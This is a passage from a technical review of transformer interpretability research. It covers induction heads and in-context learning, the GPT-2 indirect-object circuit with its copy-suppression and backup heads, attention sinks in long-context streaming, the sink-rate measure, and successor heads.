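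If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier. If induction heads are only one of several sources, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. One-layer models with smeared keys did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models with smeared keys acquired it earlier than ordinary two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues presented smeared-key models only at these two sizes, which helps explain the weak rating for large models.

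This is better evidence than timing because, as Barez and colleagues stress, the experiment intervenes on the formation of the mechanism. A general ability to compose layers, the possible common cause, can't explain the one-layer model's improvement, because that model has no later layer to compose with. Smeared keys could still help in other ways, since any head that benefits from recognising pairs of neighbouring tokens could use them. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, and leave open whether bigger models rely on something more.

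Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) have since used a similar design in much larger models. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, they mixed each token's keys and values with those of the previous token, which adds only four learned numbers per head. One layer of this kind learned an artificial induction task faster than two ordinary layers. They also trained models with up to 19 billion parameters and reported better performance or faster learning, although their aim was to improve language models, not to find out where in-context learning comes from.

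### Removing heads from small models

Olsson and colleagues consider ablation their best evidence. They set one head's output to zero while keeping the other heads' attention patterns the same as in the intact model. They repeated this for each head at each saved point in training, on 10,000 texts. The method measures the effect of the information a head writes, but not its influence on where later heads attend. A previous-token head may therefore look unimportant even though the induction heads need it to attend to the right tokens.

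In the small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score, but a higher score doesn't always mean a better model. The score probably rose because ordinary prediction and in-context learning can both predict some of the same tokens. If an ablation damages ordinary prediction, in-context learning has more left to contribute, and the gap between early and late tokens widens.

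In a second comparison, the researchers recorded how the loss on each token shifted during the phase change, and checked whether removing a head shifted the losses in the same direction or the opposite one. Removing induction heads tended to reverse the phase change, with some exceptions that the researchers couldn't explain. In the six-layer model without MLPs, a head that was not an induction head developed late in training, and removing it had a similar effect. In the six-layer model with MLPs, one induction head affected the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from the others.

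The evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is strong only for models without MLPs. In those models, the logits are essentially a sum of separate contributions, and only attention heads can bring in information from earlier tokens, so removing heads one at a time is a reasonable way to measure how much each contributes to in-context learning. With MLPs, the contributions no longer add up this way. An MLP might use information from two heads but work well enough with one, so removing either head would do little damage. Removing a head could also disrupt an MLP just by shifting its usual inputs, which would make the head look more important than it is.

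They did no ablations on the full-scale models. The largest has 1,600 heads, and testing each one on 10,000 texts at every snapshot would have taken a lot of compute. Others have since ablated heads in larger models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) reports that removing enough induction heads lowers both few-shot performance and the in-context learning score, but removing function vector heads, which carry a representation of the task, hurts few-shot performance more.

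### Heads that translate and match categories

Olsson and colleagues suggested that a fuzzy form of induction could connect copying repeated names with translating sentences. The fuzzy rule completes [A\*][B\*] ... [A] with [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B in the model's internal representations. If A and B are translations of A\* and B\*, the rule outputs the translation of B\*.

They looked for examples in the 13-billion-parameter model and described three heads, all of which also attend in the induction pattern on repeated random tokens:

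| Head | Prefix matching score | Copying score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Category matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

On a sentence about a temple in English, then French, then German, the translation head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation came next. Its attention jumped around somewhat because word order and token counts differ between languages. The head did not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, though it helped overall, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output. Its copying score is low. Olsson and colleagues say they forgot to include a start token in the copying test, which gave some heads misleadingly low scores, but they don't identify which ones.

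The category-matching test used made-up lists of two-word items, each followed by a number for its category: 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. When the model was about to predict a label, the head mostly attended to earlier items of the same category. From "January bird", for example, it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" shares a word with it. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to the correct positions. With four equally common categories, that figure would be only about 25% if the head spread its attention evenly over the earlier labels.

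One possible reason that the same head does both literal and fuzzy induction is that it runs one general algorithm, with literal copying as the special case in which A\* is A and B\* is B. Another is that it copies literally when it reads token embeddings directly, and matches more abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have computed from them. Olsson and colleagues did not test these explanations.

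Three selected heads out of 1,600 can't show how much in-context learning works this way, so the researchers claim only that the explanation is plausible. A head that can translate also may not do most of the model's translation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) later attributed word-level translation to "concept-level" induction heads, which copy whole words and work alongside the token-level ones.

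### From the known mechanism to large models

Another argument is that induction heads should lower the loss on later tokens, at least somewhat, in any model that has them. They search the text for earlier cases like the current one and predict whatever followed, much as a nearest-neighbour algorithm bases a prediction on the most similar past examples. This method works better with more examples, and a longer text supplies more of them.

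In a two-layer model without MLPs, the only plausible alternative explanation for in-context learning is simple copying heads, but one-layer models have those too and learn little in context. An independent replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supports this account of the mechanism. The Redwood team replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised rules, and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head each rule recovered. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact one-token matches recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%.

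Induction also depends on word order, so scrambling a prompt should make the prompt less useful. Olsson and colleagues cite experiments by O'Connor and Andreas that are consistent with this. The same experiments also found that deleting everything except the nouns can lower the loss, which fits the induction account less well, but this happened only in models retrained on such text.

This evidence does not show how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer the more abstract heads, so their argument for large models rests on similarity to smaller ones. Every model with more than one layer formed induction heads, went through the phase change and ended up with about the same in-context learning score. They ask why, if a different mechanism takes over as models grow, none of these measurements shows any sign of it.

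One answer is that the score might not reflect such a change. It was about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, and the models also differed little when the score was calculated from other token positions. Yet the large model predicts better at every position. It gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, and over the rest of the text both models improve by about the same amount. Reducing the loss by 0.4 nats is probably harder when it is already low. The large model may therefore need additional mechanisms to reach the same score, and the same could be true of any model later in its training. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues are more confident that induction heads explain most in-context learning at the phase change than at the end of training.

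"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates only the timing evidence above "weak" for the claim that induction heads provide most in-context learning in large models. The alternative it treats as most compelling is that during the phase change, large models, which have many more heads, also form kinds of composition that small models have no room for. Above some size, these could together contribute more than induction heads do. The timing evidence can't rule this out, because the other heads would appear in the same window.

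## Copying heads at work in a GPT-2 circuit (2022 to 2023)

Induction heads can also take part in computations where copying the next token wouldn't help. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They tested the model on 100,000 such sentences, generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, and it was higher in 99.3% of the sentences. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this performance to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads.

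### Searching backwards from the answer

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the circuit. They copied head outputs from a version of each sentence with three unrelated names, in which no name repeats. If patching the path from a head to a receiver, such as a later head's queries, lowered the logit difference, the receiver had used information about the names from that head.

The first receiver was the final logits. Three heads clearly helped the correct name through this direct path, and two clearly hurt it. Wang and colleagues next looked for heads that affected the queries of the three helpful heads, then for heads that affected the values of the heads they had just found, and so on back to the early layers. The table lists the heads they found. Head 5.5 is head 5 in layer 5, with both numbers counted from zero.

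| Class | Heads | Main attention in the example | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" to the first "John" | Copy "John" forward one position |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, and more weakly 0.10 | Second "John" to the first | Signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, and more weakly 5.8, 5.9 | Second "John" to "went" | Signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" to the second "John" | Steer name movers away from "John" |
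| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varies | Contribute most after removal of the name movers |

### Induction heads as a signal

At the second "John", an induction head attends to "went", because "went" followed the first "John". Copying it would raise the logit of "went", which is neither the next word ("gave") nor the correct answer at the end of the sentence. The S-inhibition heads instead use the induction head's output to change where the name movers attend. They attend from the final "to" back to the second "John", read what the induction and duplicate-token heads have written there, and pass it on to the name movers' queries. Those queries then match the first "John" less well,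 so the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it.

To check what the induction and duplicate-token heads contribute, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from other sentences. When the new sentence had the repeated name in the other position, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. When the new sentence had different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% as large. So these heads carry information about where the earlier occurrence was, and very little about which name it was.

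Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are otherwise ordinary induction heads. They have two of the five highest induction scores in GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens, where they do raise the logit of the token they attend to. They also get input from previous-token heads, as induction heads usually do. Path patching into their keys at "went" showed significant effects from 2.2 and 4.11, the two strongest previous-token heads in the model, while patching into their queries showed none. Wang and colleagues did not check this composition in the weights. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) does so for all pairs of heads in GPT-2, and ranks 4.11 first among the heads that write to the keys of each of the model's five induction heads.

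Head 5.1 is also an induction head, but it isn't in the circuit. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) offer a likely reason in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They found 5.1 mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row repeat, whereas 5.5 responds strongly to a single repeated token. In these sentences, only the name repeats.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports similar classes of heads in GPT-2 medium. However, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer model with two heads that solves a symbolic version of the task perfectly.

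### What the signal contains

The S-inhibition heads send two kinds of information to the name movers, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the repeated name is still "John", but its first occurrence is now where "Mary" was. The resulting logit differences were close to

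$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it points to the other name. $S_{\text{tok}}$ works the same way for the name's identity, and is 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as identity. With both reversed, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, and the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

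Wang and colleagues expected the position information to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences of the name. Kissane and colleagues found a simpler cue, whether the repeated name had first come before or after "and". They found it using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a layer's output down into more interpretable features, and then tested it without them. At the second occurrence of the name, they replaced the outputs of the two attention layers that contain the induction heads with outputs from sentences that had other names and extra text at the beginning and between the occurrences, but kept the name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured relative to removing the outputs altogether. Using outputs from sentences that differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and" preserved only 43%. The cue may be peculiar to this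 task, since all 15 templates join the two names with "and".

### Testing the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit. They used mean ablation over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes information about which names appear and which one repeats but keeps the grammar. They did not ablate the MLPs.

Faithfulness compares the circuit's performance with the full model's. With all other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, or about 3.10 out of 3.56.

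A circuit is complete if it and the full model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. They did when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But a greedy search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, almost the entire original effect. These sets mixed heads from several classes and were hard to interpret.

The minimality test checks whether every head is needed. For each head, there was a set of other heads such that, once that set was removed, removing the head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. Some heads, such as the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, barely pass. The induction and S-inhibition heads matter a lot. Removing all four induction heads left the circuit with a logit difference of 0.97, and removing all four S-inhibition heads left it with 0.24.

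The 87% is the least informative of these results. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46, but did much worse on completeness. The percentage also depends heavily on the method of measurement. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports a median well above 100% when ablating the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads, which matches the original hypothesis more closely. Ablating at every token position, instead of only those the circuit leaves out, lowered the score. Even with the original method, scores varied greatly from one sentence to the next.

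A circuit can also score well on average without reproducing the model's mistakes, because the model makes few of them. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that the circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. They then searched for missing heads and added 63 combinations of head and token position. On 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong, the additions raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on the correct sentences by only 0.41 percentage points. Some of the added heads alter the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers. Others alter the keys at the names themselves, which Wang and colleagues had thought unlikely to matter much.

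The circuit also differs from the full model on sentences that repeat both names, where the circuit performs better. Wang and colleagues predicted that such sentences would cause errors in the model. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something away, the full model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. Repeating "John" a third time instead gave only 0.4% errors, so the extra sentence was not the cause. According to *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the circuit does better because it passes information to the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John", so it doesn't detect that "Mary" repeats too. Adding ten connections from the second "Mary" brought the circuit close to the full model while keeping all the original heads.

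A head's importance depends on what the other heads are doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared noising each head with denoising it. The duplicate-token and previous-token heads had almost no effect under denoising, since they matter only when other heads are active too. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports a similar dependence between pairs among ten of the circuit's heads. Induction and S-inhibition heads showed the largest joint effect beyond their separate effects, and almost no redundancy. Methods that score heads individually can therefore miss essential parts of the circuit. For example, *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) describes an automated method that drops some S-inhibition heads when it has to find a small circuit.

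### A head that suppresses copying

The negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 look odd in a circuit for this task. They attend to the right name and then lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that they hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied 10.7 on general web text and found that it does much the same thing everywhere:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
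2. The head attends back to that earlier appearance.
3. It lowers the token's logit.

After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In the name task, the head suppresses the correct name, but too weakly to change the model's answer.

The head's weights fit this description. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also tested the head's attention by using the output direction for a predicted token as the query, and for 95.7% of the vocabulary the best-matching key was the same token. A comparison using ordinary embeddings for both the query and the key made it unlikely that the head was simply matching identical tokens, which was a possibility because GPT-2 uses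 one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and only the part of that output that lowered each token's own logit. They measured how far this moved the model's predictions from the original ones, and compared that with the shift from completely ablating the head's direct effect. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the effect. This is high for a whole distribution of text, but the test takes the head's attention to the selected tokens as given, so it doesn't explain why the head suppresses strongly in some cases and weakly in others.

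Copy suppression also accounts for the "anti-copying" heads that Olsson and colleagues had noticed in large models. These heads attend to the same token as induction heads but lower its logit, which McDougall and colleagues call anti-induction. Across several model families, heads that suppressed the correct name more strongly also tended to show more anti-induction on repeated random tokens, and head 10.7 ranked first in GPT-2 small on both measures. A copy-suppression head may not need to find the repetition itself, because it can respond to the induction heads' prediction of the next token.

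It is still unclear why training produces heads like this. McDougall and colleagues speculate that the heads might reduce overconfidence or correct the crude copying of earlier heads.

### What happens when the name movers are removed

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads now had larger direct effects, and they called the eight strongest that had no other role "backup name movers". This was the first known case of self-repair in a language model.

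In the intact model, four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two favour the repeated name. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't be responding to the ablation, because they are in the same layer as the first two name movers and all heads in a layer work in parallel.

Copy suppression explains part of the repair. Ablating the name movers leaves less of a prediction to suppress, so the negative heads lower the correct name's logit less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much every later head's direct contribution changed, and attributed 39% of the total repair to the two negative heads. Backup heads, by contrast, raise the logit of whatever they attend to. They attend less to a name that the name movers are copying, so ablating the name movers increases their attention to the correct name and raises its logit. The signal that makes backup heads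 respond to the name movers' activity is unknown. It doesn't seem to be the predicted name itself, because deleting the output direction for that name from the name movers' output made little difference to most backup heads.

Ahmad and colleagues have since tested whether these heads switch on only after damage. As in their true-or-false task, they reversed the signal step by step, here in name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and measured the response of the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, and all seven already opposed the name movers in the intact model. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Head 11.10 at first responded nonlinearly, apparently because it receives much of the name movers' signal through 10.7. When they also held 10.7 to the reversed signal, 11.10 responded linearly too.

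This changes how the backup heads are interpreted more than which heads are in the circuit. The name movers seem to constantly suppress most of the backup heads that respond, and ablation removes that suppression. However, the slopes for the backup heads are small, and those for 10.1 and 10.6 are indistinguishable from zero. Ahmad and colleagues also found that replacing 9.6 with its average, the kind of ablation Wang and colleagues used, pushed its signal outside the natural range for 40% of sentence pairs. Some of the original backup effect may therefore come from the ablation itself.

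## Attention to the first token noticed and named (2019 to 2023)

In 2019, researchers saw that many attention heads attend to the first token of the text. Elhage and colleagues described the same pattern in induction heads in 2021, noting that these heads usually attend to the first token when they find no match. Researchers treated the pattern as a side note until 2023, when a team working on very long texts found that language models can break down if they lose access to the first few tokens.

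### Null attention and no-ops

*Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019), an early report of attention to the first token, presented a tool for plotting every head's attention at once. On the input "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", many heads in GPT-2 small put all their attention on the first token, the word "The". Vig suggested that a head produces this "null" pattern when the text lacks the linguistic property the head responds to.

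Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, then measured attention to the first token on sentences from Wikipedia. In GPT-2 small, the first token received 57% of attention on average and over 97% in some heads, though heads in the earliest layers gave it little. In a sentence of 28 tokens, roughly the average length, a head that spread its attention evenly over all visible tokens would give the first one only about 14% on average. Vig and Belinkov labeled attention to the first token "null attention" and excluded it from the rest of their analysis. They thought attention went there by default when no other token was relevant, but they didn't test this.

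Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, presented more evidence for a similar idea. BERT is a Transformer that can attend to text on both sides of each token and is trained to fill in masked words. Separator tokens in its input mark where each passage ends. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separators, although they made up only two of the 128 tokens in a typical segment and would have received 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly.

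Clark and colleagues speculated that attending to a separator is a "no-op", which lets a head do nothing when its function doesn't apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator. Clark and colleagues also found that slightly changing the attention to separators made very little difference to BERT's loss from layer 5 onwards, where that attention becomes high. If separators instead collected a summary of the passage for other heads to read, they should attend broadly to the passage, but more than 90% of their attention went to themselves and each other.

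In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) tested whether heads write little when they attend to separators. They multiplied attention weights by vector lengths, much as Elhage and colleagues did later. By this measure, separators contributed little. The more attention a separator got, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words).

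### Losing the first tokens

A chatbot generates text one token at a time. At each step, every head uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The causal mask ensures that these never change, so the program can store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. In GPT-2 small, the cache grows by 18,432 numbers per token, since each of the 144 heads adds a 64-number key and a 64-number value.

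The cache eventually takes up too much memory, and models perform badly on texts much longer than those in their training data. Sliding-window attention, which keeps only the most recent tokens in the cache and deletes the oldest whenever a new one arrives, looks like a simple solution to both problems.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that predictions get much worse as soon as the first tokens leave the window. With a window of the 1,024 most recent tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 5,158 on a 65,000-token book, which is as bad as guessing evenly among 5,158 tokens. Keeping the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones lowered perplexity to 5.40.

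The softmax explains why deleting one token can do so much damage. If a head gives the first token a share $a$ of its attention, deleting that token changes every other weight to

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1-a}$$

With $a = 0.8$, the other weights become five times as large. If the first token's value vector was close to zero, the head now adds about five times as much to the residual stream. This can happen in many heads at once. In Llama-2-7B, outside the lowest two layers, the 4,096th token of a text often gives more than half its attention to the first one. Clark and colleagues' sensitivity test covered only small changes in attention, so it could not have revealed this failure.

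Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Infinite*, independently found that the first tokens must stay in the cache, but explained it differently. They argued that these tokens implicitly encode absolute position, and that their vectors occupy a separate region which a head's output can't reach without them. The two explanations may be closer than they seem, because if that region contains value vectors near zero, a head without the first tokens can no longer produce an output near zero.

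Xiao and colleagues called their method StreamingLLM. It numbers tokens by their place in the cache, so the model never treats the first tokens as further away than the length of the cache. Perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens. Recomputing the whole window at every step also works, presumably because the model then processes the oldest token in the window as the start of a text, but StreamingLLM was up to 22 times faster. StreamingLLM does not extend a model's memory, however. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, a version of Llama-2 answered 75% of questions correctly when the answer was 1,840 tokens back, and none when it was 2,300 tokens back.

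The damage from losing the first tokens varied greatly between models, as these perplexities on 400,000 tokens of books show:

| Model | Cache size | No first tokens kept | One | Two | Four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-7B | 2,048 | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 2,048 | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 2,048 | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |

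Xiao and colleagues concluded that models generally need about four initial tokens, but in this table only Llama-2-7B does. One is enough for the other three models.

### What the experiments showed and what they left open

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the first tokens matter because of their meaning or their position by replacing the first four with line breaks. The perplexity of Llama-2-13B was 5.60, compared with 5.40 for the original tokens, a difference of only 0.04 nats. So the first tokens matter here almost entirely because of their position. Line breaks aren't an ideal substitute, though, because in some models they attract a lot of attention even in the middle of a text.

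Xiao and colleagues also plotted the average attention of every head in Llama-2-7B. In the lowest two layers, tokens attended mostly to their recent neighbours. In the layers above, heads throughout the model attended heavily to the first token. Vig and Belinkov had similarly found that the earliest layers of GPT-2 direct little attention to that token.

Xiao and colleagues called such tokens "attention sinks". In *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, a 2025 account of the discovery published by MIT HAN Lab, Xiao traces the name to graph theory, where a sink is a node with arrows leading in but none leading out. In their 2026 survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues credit the 2023 work with first formally identifying the phenomenon, although the observations from 2019 clearly describe the same thing.

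Xiao and colleagues conjectured that sinks absorb the attention that softmax forces heads to assign, and that the first tokens become sinks because every later token can attend to them. This can't fully explain the sinks in BERT, where every token can attend to every other. Clark and colleagues pointed out that BERT's separators are always present and never masked, which may make them similarly convenient as sinks.

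The line-break test doesn't show whether softmax causes sinks. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly by training small models whose attention weights didn't have to sum to one, and found almost no sinks. Other researchers have since proposed several purposes for sinks and connected them to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few channels of the residual stream.

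### Training with a dedicated sink token

If models need a place for unused attention, it should help to provide one during training. Xiao and colleagues trained two models with 160 million parameters on the same data. One was an ordinary model. The other had an extra token, with a learned embedding, at the start of every training text. They also trained a third model with a modified softmax, which adds 1 to the denominator:

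$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

This is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are both zero, and it lets the weights on the real tokens sum to less than one.

The table compares the first two models on a book, with 1,024 tokens in the cache. For the model with a sink token, the first token kept is the sink token.

| First tokens kept | Ordinary model | Model with a sink token |
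| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.87 | 1,235 |
| One | 18.49 | 18.01 |
| Two | 18.05 | 18.01 |
| Four | 18.05 | 18.02 |

The model with a sink token reached its best perplexity with that token alone, whereas the ordinary model needed two first tokens. When both models keep one token, the advantage is only about 0.03 nats. Their training losses and benchmark scores were also similar. They differed more in the top row, where no first tokens are kept. There the ordinary model lost about 0.4 nats, and the model with a sink token lost 4.2. Training with a dedicated token seems to have made the model much more dependent on it. The attention plots are consistent with this, because heads in every layer, including the lowest, now attended to the sink token.

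Adding a second sink token did not help. The model came to rely on both, and keeping only one gave a perplexity of 25.73. The model with the modified softmax had a perplexity of 19.90 with only the first token kept, and needed the first four to reach 18.01. So letting heads assign less than their full attention did not stop the model from using its first tokens as sinks.

### The sink rate

Xiao and colleagues identified sinks mainly from plots, which makes it hard to compare models with thousands of heads. Gu and colleagues introduced a measure that Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, call the sink rate. For a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads and a text of $T$ tokens, numbered from 1, it is

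$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\!\left( \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} A^{l,h}_{i,1} > \epsilon \right)$$

The inner sum gives a head's average attention to the first token. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if this average is above the threshold $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise, so the sink rate is the share of heads whose average is above $\epsilon$.

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is always 1.

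| Attention to the first token from later positions | Average | Above 0.3 | Above 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 from every position | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.98 from two thirds of positions, 0.01 from the rest | 0.66 | Yes | No |
| 0.40 from every position | 0.41 | Yes | No |
| Spread evenly over all visible tokens | 0.07 | No | No |

The sink rate is 75% with a threshold of 0.3 and 25% with a threshold of 0.8. The second head could be an induction head that finds a match a third of the time, so a head can count as a sink head and still do useful work.

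The threshold also affects the sink rates reported for real models. Gu and colleagues report a rate of 99% for Llama 3 8B at a threshold of 0.3, while Barbero and colleagues report 46% for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B at 0.8. They used different texts, but the threshold probably accounts for most of the difference. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, the rate at 0.8 is 78%. This is a share of heads, although Barbero and colleagues' introduction describes it as almost 80% of the attention.

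Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the threshold. They chose 0.3 because it was fairly strict and made the result less dependent on text length than higher thresholds did. They also fixed the length at 64 tokens, since very short texts inflate the averages. With four tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly averages 0.52 and would count as a sink head at 0.3. The exact threshold matters less for comparisons within a study. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), for example, reports the same overall trends at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5.

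Su and colleagues describe another definition, which classifies tokens instead of heads. A token is a sink if the total attention it receives is more than some multiple of the average, such as 1,000 times. Each position gives out a total of 1, so the average received is also 1, and no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can meet that threshold.

Gu and colleagues used the sink rate to test the importance of meaning more thoroughly than the line-break experiment had, by replacing the whole text with random tokens. At a threshold of 0.3, the rate fell only from 99% to 91% in Llama 3 8B and from 77% to 70% in GPT-2 XL, though it fell from 97% to 75% in Mistral-7B. They also repeated the sink-token experiment with a model of about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings. Without a sink token, 18% of heads had a sink at the first token. With one, 74% had a sink at the added token and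 none had one at the first ordinary token, and the loss was practically the same.

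## Successor heads (2023 onward)

When an induction head attends to a token, it raises the logit of that same token. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) described heads that instead raise the logit of the next item in an ordered sequence. When one of these heads attends to "Monday", "Tuesday" becomes more likely. The text doesn't have to contain an earlier "Monday" followed by "Tuesday", because the model's weights encode the order of the days.

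Gould and colleagues tested eight kinds of sequence: numerals, number words ("three"), ordinal words ("third"), letters, days, months, abbreviated days and abbreviated months. They found successor heads in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

### From "Monday" to "Tuesday"

The search used the models' weights and no running text. Gould and colleagues took the OV table, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, and added the first MLP block to it:

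$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

They call it the effective OV circuit. It processes "Monday" in four steps:

1. $W_E$ gives the token's embedding.
2. $\text{MLP}_0$, the first MLP block, transforms the embedding.
3. $W_{OV}$ gives the vector that the head would write if all its attention were on "Monday".
4. $W_U$ turns this vector into logits, and in a successor head "Tuesday" comes out on top.

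A head's successor score is the share of tokens in the eight sequences that the circuit maps to the right successor. Heads that score above one half count as successor heads.

The first MLP matters because the raw embeddings don't yet have the form that later layers work with. In *Circuits Updates*, an informal report from Anthropic's interpretability team, Ameisen and Batson (2024) noticed a sharp change in how an 18-layer model represents these tokens between the embedding and the first MLP's output. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) saw a similar jump at the first layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, when they tested a geometric description of how it represents numbers.

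Gould and colleagues tested whether the MLP before the head does the incrementing itself, leaving the head only to pass on the answer. They left out the head and sent the MLP's output straight to the unembedding, which produced the right successor less than 1% of the time.

The effective OV circuit leaves out every layer between the first MLP and the head, and it describes the head's output only if the head attends to "Monday". Ameisen and Batson found that heads chosen this way do matter when the model runs normally, but that the model also needs other heads. Their best head mapped about 80% of tokens to the right successor, and the next best about 60%. They ran the model on sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5" and mean-ablated each head separately. The three heads with the best scores ranked first, third and fifth by their effect on the correct logit. The heads that ranked second and fourth are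 in layers 3 and 5, well before the successor heads in layers 10, 11 and 13, so they may supply information to those heads or to later MLPs.

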